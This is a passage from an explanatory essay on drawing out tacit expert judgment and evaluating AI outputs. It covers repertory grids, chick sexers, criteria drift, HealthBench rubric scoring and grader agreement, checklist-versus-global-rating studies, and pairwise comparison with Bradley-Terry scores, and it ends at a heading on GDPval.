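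The figures are good evidence against relying on one expert's account, but they don't measure tacit knowledge. The list includes only steps that at least one surgeon put into words, so it leaves out anything no surgeon could describe. An expert may also have skipped a step because it seemed too obvious to teach, or because they do the procedure differently.

### Comparing cases side by side

Some experts find it easier to compare cases than to explain one. In the repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s, they compare cases three at a time. An interviewer might show the translator three versions of a sentence and ask how two of them are alike and different from the third. If she says that two sound spoken and one sounds written, "spoken to written" becomes a scale. The interviewer shows her new sets of three to find more scales until she starts repeating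 herself, and then she rates every version on every scale. The method pushes her to name differences, including ones she never uses, but policy capturing can show which scales her verdicts follow.

Sorting requires even less explanation from the expert. The expert sorts photographs of cells into piles, and an analyst looks for what the photographs in each pile have in common. The most useful cases are pairs of nearly identical photographs that the expert puts in different piles, because few differences could explain the choice. Sorting fails when the analyst can't see the difference, or when the piles differ in several ways.

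### The chick sexers

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within a day of hatching. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, looks at a pinhead-sized bead for about half a second, and classifies up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) reports that sexers say they often have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found a cue they could teach in about a minute. Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades without seeing what distinguished the males from the females. The researchers took the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the male bead bulged outwards and the female bead was flat or hollow.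 Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference in training.

The researchers then tested people who knew nothing about chicks on the same 18 pictures. About half of them read a one-page sheet explaining where to look and what shape to look for, and everyone took the test again. Five professional sexers also took it.

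| | Pictures correct | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who did not get the sheet did slightly worse the second time. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that both groups were using the same cue.

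The study doesn't show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The pictures came from a researcher who wanted to illustrate rare and difficult types, and none of the professional sexers had seen pictures of this kind before. With a live chick, they can press on an ambiguous bead to see its shape better. They estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy on live birds, and some said the rarest types took years. The researchers also tested the rule on the same pictures they had used to find it, so the result doesn't show how well the rule works on new ones.

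Still, the expert only had to point, and someone else described in words what the expert had pointed to. The study also suggests a good test for any elicited criterion, which is to give it to novices and see whether their verdicts on new cases move towards the experts'.

### Criteria that change during grading

Experts who do write down criteria often change them once they start grading. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs. The participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones as they saw more of the model's behavior. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to do some grading to work out what those criteria were.

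A rubric written before anyone has looked at the model's work will therefore probably miss some of its faults. If an expert's standard shifts partway through a batch, the same page can pass early on and fail later. A sensible order is to have experts give overall verdicts on a first batch, interview them about those verdicts, and draft the criteria from the interviews. The experts can then revise the draft on a second batch, finalize it, and regrade the earlier items with it. A third batch, not used for drafting, shows whether the criteria reproduce the experts' overall verdicts.

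*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence at Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations. Interviewers show senior practitioners AI-generated answers and ask which cues and comparisons led to each judgment. Staff draft standards from the transcripts, refine them on examples, and finalize them before adjusting a language-model judge to match expert labels. Most of the experts who label the answers did not help write the standards, so their agreement tests whether the standards make sense to other people. On the neutrality of answers about the news, agreement reached 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. That is good reliability, but experts can agree on how to apply a standard that leaves out something they would all have noticed.

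The company chooses experts by giving candidates practice cases and checking how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, not whether their answers match its own. That may suit news analysis, but it is a drawback for tacit skills because it could reject a nurse who judges a baby's condition correctly without being able to explain how.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated criteria help a model imitate an expert. Nine experts had scored business proposals and later filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and criteria. The researchers edited a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce each expert's scores. Adding the stated criteria to the expert's background made the match worse for seven experts, better for one and no different for one. But putting a few scored examples into the unedited model's prompt improved its match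 for all nine.

The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. But the small model may also have been bad at using long descriptions, and even the best matches were below 50%. The result supports collecting scored examples in addition to criteria rather than in place of them.

The experts' time and patience also limit what a team can collect. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). The teaching experts tired of repetitive tasks, worried about their knowledge going into training data, and struggled to design criteria because they knew too little about AI. Asking experts to judge real outputs first would probably help with the last problem, because they don't need to understand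 AI to say that a chatbot's advice is bad.

### Getting a group judgment

Experts who discuss a question as a group tend to follow whoever is senior or speaks first. The Delphi method avoids this by having each expert answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. This repeats until the answers stop changing much or reach a level of agreement set in advance.

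Delphi works well when a group has to agree on something, such as the criteria for a rubric. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) sensibly uses each method for a different part of a course on recognising sepsis. Critical decision interviews supplied realistic scenarios, and a Delphi study with sepsis leaders settled the content and form of the training. However, Delphi participants may drift towards the majority view because they see a summary of the group's answers. The group is likely to drop a criterion that one perceptive expert finds hard to defend in writing.

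In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts study the question and give private estimates. They then see everyone's anonymised answers and discuss why they differ, without having to agree. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the coordinator averages these.

Suppose four biologists estimate the chance that a flask of cells will survive its next transfer at 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%, an average of 70%. They discuss their estimates, and the fourth points out debris that the others had taken for dust. They then estimate again, giving 70%, 60%, 60% and 30%, an average of 55%. If the cells die, the squared error of the group's forecast has fallen from 0.49 (0.7²) to about 0.30 (0.55²). By scoring forecasts for many flasks this way, the coordinator can learn whether discussion helps and whose estimates deserve more weight.

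Translators' ratings can't be checked against a physical outcome, such as whether cells died. If the ratings converge after a discussion, the translators may have noticed something real, or one of them may have persuaded the others. Evaluators should keep the private first ratings because they are the only record of what each translator thought before hearing from the rest.

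## Rubrics and the models that apply them

After experts choose criteria, someone has to apply them to each piece of work and turn the results into a score. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions, does this on a large scale. Other researchers have since rerun it, adapted it and looked for weaknesses in it.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

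HealthBench has 5,000 conversations. Each ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the reply. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in an open-source collection from the UK AI Security Institute. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and also agreed on 34 that apply to many. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark, puts HealthBench's total at 48,562 criteria.

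Each criterion carries positive points for something a good answer contains or negative points for a mistake. The score for one conversation is

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a parent writes that their baby is hot and won't feed, and physicians have written five criteria for the reply.

| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
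| Tells the parent to have the baby seen today | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Asks how old the baby is | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lists warning signs | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives a medicine dose without knowing the baby's weight | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **17** | **17** |

Both answers score 17/25 = 0.68. The long one lost points for unsafe advice about medicine but regained them with warning signs and thermometer tips. Most doctors would presumably prefer the short one. A bigger penalty would fix this case, but only if the physicians had anticipated the problem.

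An answer can score below zero if its penalties exceed its points. The model's overall score is its average across conversations, or zero if that average is negative. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions, so a model can gain a lot by giving more complete answers.

### Checking the grader against physicians

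Physicians can't grade every answer from every new model, so GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, does the grading. It decides whether an answer meets each criterion, one criterion at a time. To check these decisions, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician grades on the 34 shared criteria (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). Two physicians usually graded each case.

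OpenAI measured agreement with a statistic called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", the calculation starts with precision, the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician agreed with, and recall, the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader also gave.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the more common verdict doesn't dominate the score. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI answers to medical questions, repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested another grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The models therefore agree with physicians on these criteria about as well as physicians agree with one another.

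That is a low bar. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, and 77% of their verdicts were "met". At that pass rate, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so the physicians' kappa is only around 0.37. (Borgohain and Mariathas trace most of the disagreement to particular cases rather than to particular physicians.)

The check also leaves out the criteria written for a single conversation, which make up most of the rubric. Gemma passed the check on the shared criteria but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific ones, and the *MeditronFO* team chose not to compare its scores with published ones. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini as the grader and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.205 on a sample of HealthBench's hardest conversations, compared with OpenAI's published score of 0.02. Sampling error is far too small to explain the difference, so most of it probably comes from the grader, which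 makes a HealthBench score hard to interpret without knowing which model graded it.

### How doctors and newer models score

Physicians who answered HealthBench conversations without AI scored 0.13 on average. Physicians who could use OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. The score of 0.13 probably understates how well doctors answer health questions. The physicians without AI may have written short answers and lost points for completeness, though the scores alone don't show this.

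In 2026 OpenAI followed up with HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations between clinicians and chatbots. At least three physicians reviewed each example, and the scoring penalises long answers, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides. About a third of the examples come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations. These are the scores from April 2026 in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*:

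| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Here the physicians match one leading model and outperform another. The two tests differ in too many ways to say how much of the change comes from the length penalty.

OpenAI also had physicians judge answers directly. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel rated answers from a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above answers written by physicians. This suggests that the models' lead doesn't come only from how the rubrics add up points. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and completeness was again one of the qualities the panel rated.

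### What a written rubric makes possible

Because every point comes from a written criterion, outsiders can look for bad criteria. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119 and American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. They had a model grade the same answers twice, once with a plain machine translation of the criteria and once with the adapted version. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when the model repeated its grading. Some translated criteria had penalised advice that was correct in Japan. If the physicians had only given each answer a mark out of ten, nobody could have found and corrected these country-specific assumptions.

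The ranking of 18 models hardly changed, though, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817 between the two versions (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A leaderboard can therefore look stable even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong.

The weights are harder to audit, because a reader can see that a criterion is worth seven points but not why. *GAPS* (2025), a competing benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no reasons for ranking one criterion above another.

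Rubrics also provide useful feedback, because a developer learns very little from a score of 0.6 but can see what to work on from a list of missed criteria. The main weaknesses of the models that Hisada and colleagues tested were awareness of context and knowledge specific to Japan. A model grader can also apply the same criteria to a new model months later, and it doesn't get tired or bored the way Goldberg's psychologists presumably did.

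### Why experienced doctors lost points

Medical schools had trouble with checklists long before anyone tested chatbots. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students move between rooms and interview actors who play patients. An examiner usually uses a checklist to record what each student asks and does.

*OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) tested whether people score higher as they gain experience. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors each did two 15-minute interviews. An examiner filled in a yes-or-no checklist and gave global ratings, which are broad judgments of how well the person conducted the interview. The practising doctors scored significantly better than both other groups on the global ratings and significantly worse than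 both on the checklist.

The usual explanation is that experienced doctors recognise a pattern early and ask only questions whose answers could change their minds. Beginners score higher on a checklist because they work through everything they were taught, while the doctor in the doorway would score very poorly.

The study was small, however, and it doesn't prove the global ratings were right. Participants also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The examiners may have been responding partly to how confident participants seemed.

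Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies that used both. Checklist scores and global ratings had an average correlation of 0.76, and examiners agreed with each other about equally well on checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78). Global ratings were more consistent across tasks (0.80 against 0.69) and usually separated experienced people from beginners as well as checklists did. The reversal that Hodges and colleagues found is therefore not the normal result. It is most likely when a checklist rewards thoroughness and the experts' skill lies in knowing what to skip.

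### Qualities that nobody listed

Sadler (2009), an education researcher, argues in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* that preset criteria cause problems even when they are well chosen. University markers pick a few criteria from the many that could matter. Eventually, the quality of a piece of work will depend on a criterion they left out, and the marker has to ignore that criterion or break the published rules. An essay can also do well on every criterion and still strike the marker as mediocre. Criteria such as "clarity" and "coherence" overlap, and markers draw the line between them in different places. A longer list doesn't solve this, because nobody can say in advance where the list should end.

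Criteria can be made more specific by writing them for one task at a time. "Gives safe advice" is vague, but two physicians can probably agree on whether a reply tells a parent to have their baby seen today. HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria this way, and there is some evidence that it helps.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to insert a single medical error into answers to 500 HealthBench questions, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions against the rubric and calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. A rubric that didn't distinguish between the two versions would get 0.5.

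HealthBench scored 0.599, and the most common result was a tie. Rubrics with criteria specific to the question did slightly better than those with only shared criteria (0.61 against 0.54). HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question to HealthBench's eleven, did little better than chance. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, even though the clinicians agreed they mattered. A physician can write a criterion for the right dose if she expects the answer to mention that drug, but she can't anticipate every drug and every wrong dose.

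Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each type of error. The grader then caught 91% of invented evidence, but it often flagged real studies as invented. A separate fact-checker with web search flagged about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. It also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct.

These were factual errors, which are easy to describe once someone has spotted them. If a translated page is accurate but loses the narrator's humour, a search engine won't reveal the problem. The translator's rubric needs a criterion for humour, and she may not think of it until she reads the page.

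### When separate scores are not separate

Splitting a judgment into criteria helps only if the scores are independent. In what psychologists call the halo effect, a reader who likes a translation may give it high marks for rhythm, accuracy and vocabulary without thinking much about any of them.

A possible case is *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), Sovrano AI's test of business advice. Two experts graded each answer in three ways: a rubric with five qualities scored from 1 to 5, a checklist written for that question, and a ranking of all the answers. Each rubric quality correlated with the average of the other four at between 0.63 (communication) and 0.82 (actionability). A halo would produce these correlations, but good answers may also be good in several ways at once. Evaluators could check by having a different expert score each quality. If the correlations fell by more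 than ordinary disagreement between experts would explain, a halo had raised the original correlations.

The study also compared the three methods with each other, again using Kendall's tau:

| Method | Match with the same expert's own ranking | Match between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | n/a | 0.34 |
| Rubric | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Checklist | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Experts agreed with each other somewhat more when they used the checklist, but their judgments were further from what each of them preferred. The checklist may have removed both personal taste and skill from those judgments.

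Checklists can also favour the people who write them. On 33 EuroExec questions, the experts who wrote the question and its checklist also wrote an answer, and these answers met 95% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, met 62% across the full test. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because the experts had to rewrite each question or its checklist until a model failed at least 40% of the checklist. Still, experts who didn't know which answers were human ranked the human one first 74% of the time, so the checklist doesn't fully explain the human advantage.

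### Five ways to give a model a rubric

A language-model judge can read a whole rubric at once or take it in pieces. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
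- **List of items:** the judge gives a yes or no for each item separately, and a program adds them up.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights using artificial examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program keeps rewording the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The researchers tried these on school essays, answers to biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. Experts had already scored all of them. The table gives the average distance between the experts' score and the score from the judge, GPT-4.1, as a percentage of the scale. "In pieces" means decomposition for the essays and harmful requests, and the list of items for the biology answers and DNA records.

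| Task | Single rubric | In pieces | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best every time. It also beat three administrative assistants on the essays by a few points, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Smaller models sometimes did better with the list. On the biology answers, the list cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, perhaps because small models miss parts of a long rubric.

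These results may not support Polanyi's point about attending to the parts instead of the whole, because a language model rather than an expert broke up the rubrics for the essays and harmful requests, and the artificial examples may have been unrealistic. The judges were also fairly old models, and none was a reasoning model, so a current judge might handle the more complicated methods better.

### When the experts' own criteria don't help

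Lin and colleagues tested whether a judge needs the experts' explanations at all, which the RAND study did not. In their study of business proposals, adding the experts' stated criteria made a small model worse at imitating seven of the nine experts. For one expert, the share of scores that the model matched exactly fell from 32% to 18%.

The model matched about 36% of the experts' scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think this is because a reader can judge technical validity mostly from the proposal itself, but needs outside knowledge of what already exists to judge innovativeness.

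The experts were also inconsistent. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The reported percentages would fit a sample of just eight scores, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. But any evaluator can repeat this check with little effort, and should do so before treating a judge's disagreement with an expert as the judge's error.

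### Calibrating a judge on a panel

Goldfarb and colleagues describe Forum AI's method, which uses both written standards and scored examples. For news answers, its experts sort each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flag state-controlled outlets. A formula turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100. Two experts label a set of sources separately, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. Staff then adjust the judge model until it agrees with the labels about as well as the experts agree with each other, or until it stops improving. They don't change the standards at this stage, so they can't redefine a label to suit the judge.

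On sources that staff had not used for calibration, the two experts agreed on the type of source with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, and the judge scored an F1 of 0.81 against the settled labels. The company also asked two AI coding agents to write and apply their own rubrics without seeing expert labels. In identifying bad sources, the calibrated judge agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the two agents.

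That comparison slightly favors the method, because the experts' categories defined what counted as a bad source and the agents never saw those categories. The result shows that a model won't guess the experts' standards by itself, but not whether those standards are good. The calibrated judge's overall sourcing scores for whole answers also had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores, so a judge can get most of the labels right and still rank the answers quite differently.

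Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, relied more on examples. They first gave leading models the published rubrics from several medical studies. On one 19-point rubric for diagnosis, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, about as often as physicians agreed with each other, but GPT-5 agreed on only 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 on only 28%. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on 93 physician-scored answers from just two cases, which raised its agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead was unreliable, and on another task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. This differs from what Lin and colleagues found, so evaluators should test both approaches on their own task.

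Results like these show that a judge can stand in for a particular panel using a particular rubric. The judge will also copy the panel's mistakes, and it can't correct for a rubric that measures the wrong thing. Buckley and colleagues ran into the rubric problem when they gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case and had their trained judge score its answers. On all four cases that used the 19-point rubric, GPT-5 scored at least 80% after reading about 40 words. It could not have memorised the cases, because they had never been online. The researchers suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses as well as good reasoning. Physicians using the same rubric would probably have given similar marks.

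## Judging by comparing pairs

Evaluators can use pairwise judgments instead of a rubric. The translator picks the better of two pages and doesn't have to explain what she listens for or decide whether a page deserves a 7 or an 8.

### Why a choice needs no criteria

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that a person's impression of a thing varies a little each time they consider it. This variation often reverses the order of two things that are nearly equal, so people split almost evenly between them, whereas nearly everyone picks the better one when the difference is large. The split therefore indicates how far apart the two things are, even though no judge has scored either one. Thurstone used the method to measure things that have no physical scale, such as how serious people think different crimes are.

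Alastair Pollitt argued for using paired comparisons in schools in *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012). *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that comparing two pieces of work is so simple that judges can give reliable results without listing criteria or learning to apply a marking scale consistently with one another.

Comparing pairs also removes the effect of differences in strictness. Suppose a strict translator gives two pages 4 and 6 out of 10, and a lenient one gives them 7 and 9. Their marks for each page are three points apart, but both would choose the second page. Translators may still disagree about which page is better if they value different things.

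### Turning choices into scores

The usual formula for turning choices into scores comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each work has a score, and the chance that a judge prefers work A to work B depends only on the difference between their scores a and b:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Rearranging this gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b

The left side is the log-odds of A winning. If judges prefer A 70% of the time, the difference in scores is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90% preference gives 2.2.

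With three works, the scores have to fit all the results at once. Suppose translators compare three versions of a page and make ten choices for each pair. A beats B seven times, B beats C seven times, and A beats C eight times. That gives A 15 wins, B 10 and C 5. The best-fitting scores make each version's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

Only differences matter, so we can set B's score to 0. B won exactly half its comparisons, and A is as far above half as C is below it, so A and C must be equally far from B. The only thing left to find is that distance, and we can do it by trial and error:

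| Distance tried | A's expected wins over B | A's expected wins over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.80 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| 0.76 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 15.0 |

The scores are therefore 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C. They imply that A beats B 68% of the time and C 82%, close to the actual 70% and 80%. The fit would be bad if judges preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, because no single scale can represent those preferences. The formula also fails for a version that wins every comparison, since its best-fitting score is infinite.

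### Choosing which pairs to show

A hundred pages make 4,950 pairs, but judges don't need to see them all. If judges have compared A with B and B with C, the formula can estimate how A would compare with C.

Pollitt's adaptive method saves more effort by choosing the pairs as judging proceeds. After a few rounds, a program estimates the scores and starts pairing works with similar estimates. Close pairs are more informative because the result is harder to predict. The information in one choice is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that a given work wins. This is 0.25 for an even match but 0.09 when one work has a 90% chance of winning.

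The usual measure of reliability, called scale separation reliability, compares the spread of the scores with their uncertainty:

reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

If the scores have a variance of 1.5 and the average squared standard error is 0.3, reliability is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8.

Adaptive pairing can inflate this figure. In *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Tom Bramley ran simulations in which the coefficient could be high even when the simulated judges chose at random. Suppose all the pages are equally good. Some win their first comparisons by luck, and the program then pairs them with each other. Half of them win again, and the formula counts a win over a high-scoring page as evidence of even greater strength. As the scores spread out, comparisons between lucky and unlucky pages could correct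 the error, but the program rarely makes those pairs.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing pairs at random. They can also split the judges into two groups, calculate scores from each group's choices, and see how well the two sets of scores correlate. Anyone reading a high reliability figure from an adaptive study should look for a check like this.

### Other ways to judge without a rubric

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile described a way to use overall ratings without criteria, called the consensual assessment technique. People who know a field independently rate a set of works for creativity, using their own idea of what creativity is. They rate the works relative to one another rather than against an ideal. If their ratings agree well enough, the average becomes the score. This suits a quality that a community defines, like Collins's collective tacit knowledge. As with any panel,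 though, the agreement could come from a shared bias.

Experts can also compare more than two works at once, for example by picking the best and worst of several translations. Nam and colleagues used sets of three to study whether comments from different sources contained the same ideas. Teachers and language models had commented on essays and on transcripts of mathematics lessons. Experienced teachers then read three comments on the same piece and picked the one that differed most from the others. Ten mathematics educators made 640 of these choices, and seven English teachers made 458. The task resembles Kelly's repertory grid, except that the expert doesn't have to name the difference.

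The teachers did need one instruction, which for the essays was to compare the changes requested in each comment and ignore its tone and length. Standard text-similarity software did little better than guessing on the mathematics comments, apparently in part because style affects its scores. When the researchers rewrote two informal comments in formal language without changing their content, the software's similarity scores rose by 17% to 82%, while those of two language-model judges changed by 5% or less.

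GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice on 71% of the mathematics sets that experts found easy but only 44% of the hard ones, where random guessing would match 33%. It also did better at picking the odd one out than at scoring how similar two comments were, so relative judgments may be easier for models too.

### Lawyers try both methods

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of pairs and rubrics. The study gave 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for a first interview. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task.

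To compare the two methods, the researchers needed answers whose order of quality they knew in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write answers at three levels: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". They instructed it to match the chosen level on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level, so lawyers rarely saw the same answers as their colleagues.

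For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of the three levels. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed, then switched methods for the next task. In all, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

| | Pairs | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Higher-level answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
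| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look bigger than it is for any single judgment, because they pool all the judgments on a task, which hides individual mistakes. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. An evaluator with a large panel can therefore expect results similar to the first row of the table, while the second row is a better guide for an evaluator with a single lawyer.

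Pooling helps less with rubrics because averaging many scores reduces the lawyers' random errors but can't correct for a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

The time saved also depends on the number of answers. Three answers need three rubric scores or three comparisons, so comparing pairs took less than half the time. Ten answers need ten rubric scores, which would take about 47 minutes at the median speed, but comparing all 45 pairs would take about 86 minutes. With that many answers, evaluators would have to show only some of the pairs to save time.

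### Did the lawyers just prefer longer answers?

The higher-level answers were nearly always longer, and the excellent ones were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The lawyers matched it 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply picking the longer answer, but length could still have influenced them.

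To find out how much, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and gave them 300 pairs they had already judged. The excellent answers were unchanged, but the model had rewritten each weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else had changed:

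win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. L is half the fall in the win rate, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance for Q. On these assumptions, length accounts for about two thirds of that advantage, though the plausible range is roughly 44% to 94%.

Some of this may be legitimate, because a longer legal answer may cover an exception that matters. The rewritten answers may also have improved in ways besides length. But the lawyers worked very quickly. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 480 words in 1.9 minutes, and in half of the original pairs one answer was at least about 600 words longer than the other. Each answer appeared in two of the three pairs, so the lawyers had already seen some of the text, but many of them were probably skimming,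 and length is easy to notice when skimming.

Under the same assumptions, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if neither answer had a length advantage. That is close to the rubrics' 54%, but the two figures aren't fairly comparable because the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The experiment leaves real doubt about whether comparing pairs works better than scoring with rubrics.

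### Was the intended order right?

The three levels reflect what the researchers asked a model to write, which may not be what good lawyers value. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic. But the prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. The researchers also tested answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, using GPT-5.4 as the judge. Comparing pairs kept a similar advantage (58% against 45%), but no lawyers judged those answers.

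Lawyers with 20 or more years' experience agreed least with the intended order, choosing the higher-level answer 56% of the time, compared with 75% for those with three years or less. Both groups were small. If the intended order was right and pairs drew out tacit skill, we would expect the most experienced lawyers to agree with it most. Perhaps the senior lawyers paid less attention to length, or had standards that the prompt didn't include. Yang and colleagues suggest that pairs may help simply because comparing is easier than scoring, which would benefit beginners too.

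The rubrics may also have been poor. Some had more than 20 criteria, but one had only two. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons ended in a tie. Comparing pairs did better than these rubrics in the study, but rubrics that separated the levels more clearly might have closed some of the gap.

Eight language models also came closer to the intended order with pairs than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 got 89% of pairs right, far more than the lawyers, but this doesn't show that it judges legal work better, because a judge with a strong preference for long answers would score just as well on this test. Evaluators who replace experts with a model should repeat the length reversal on it before trusting its choices.

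### GDPval and its graders

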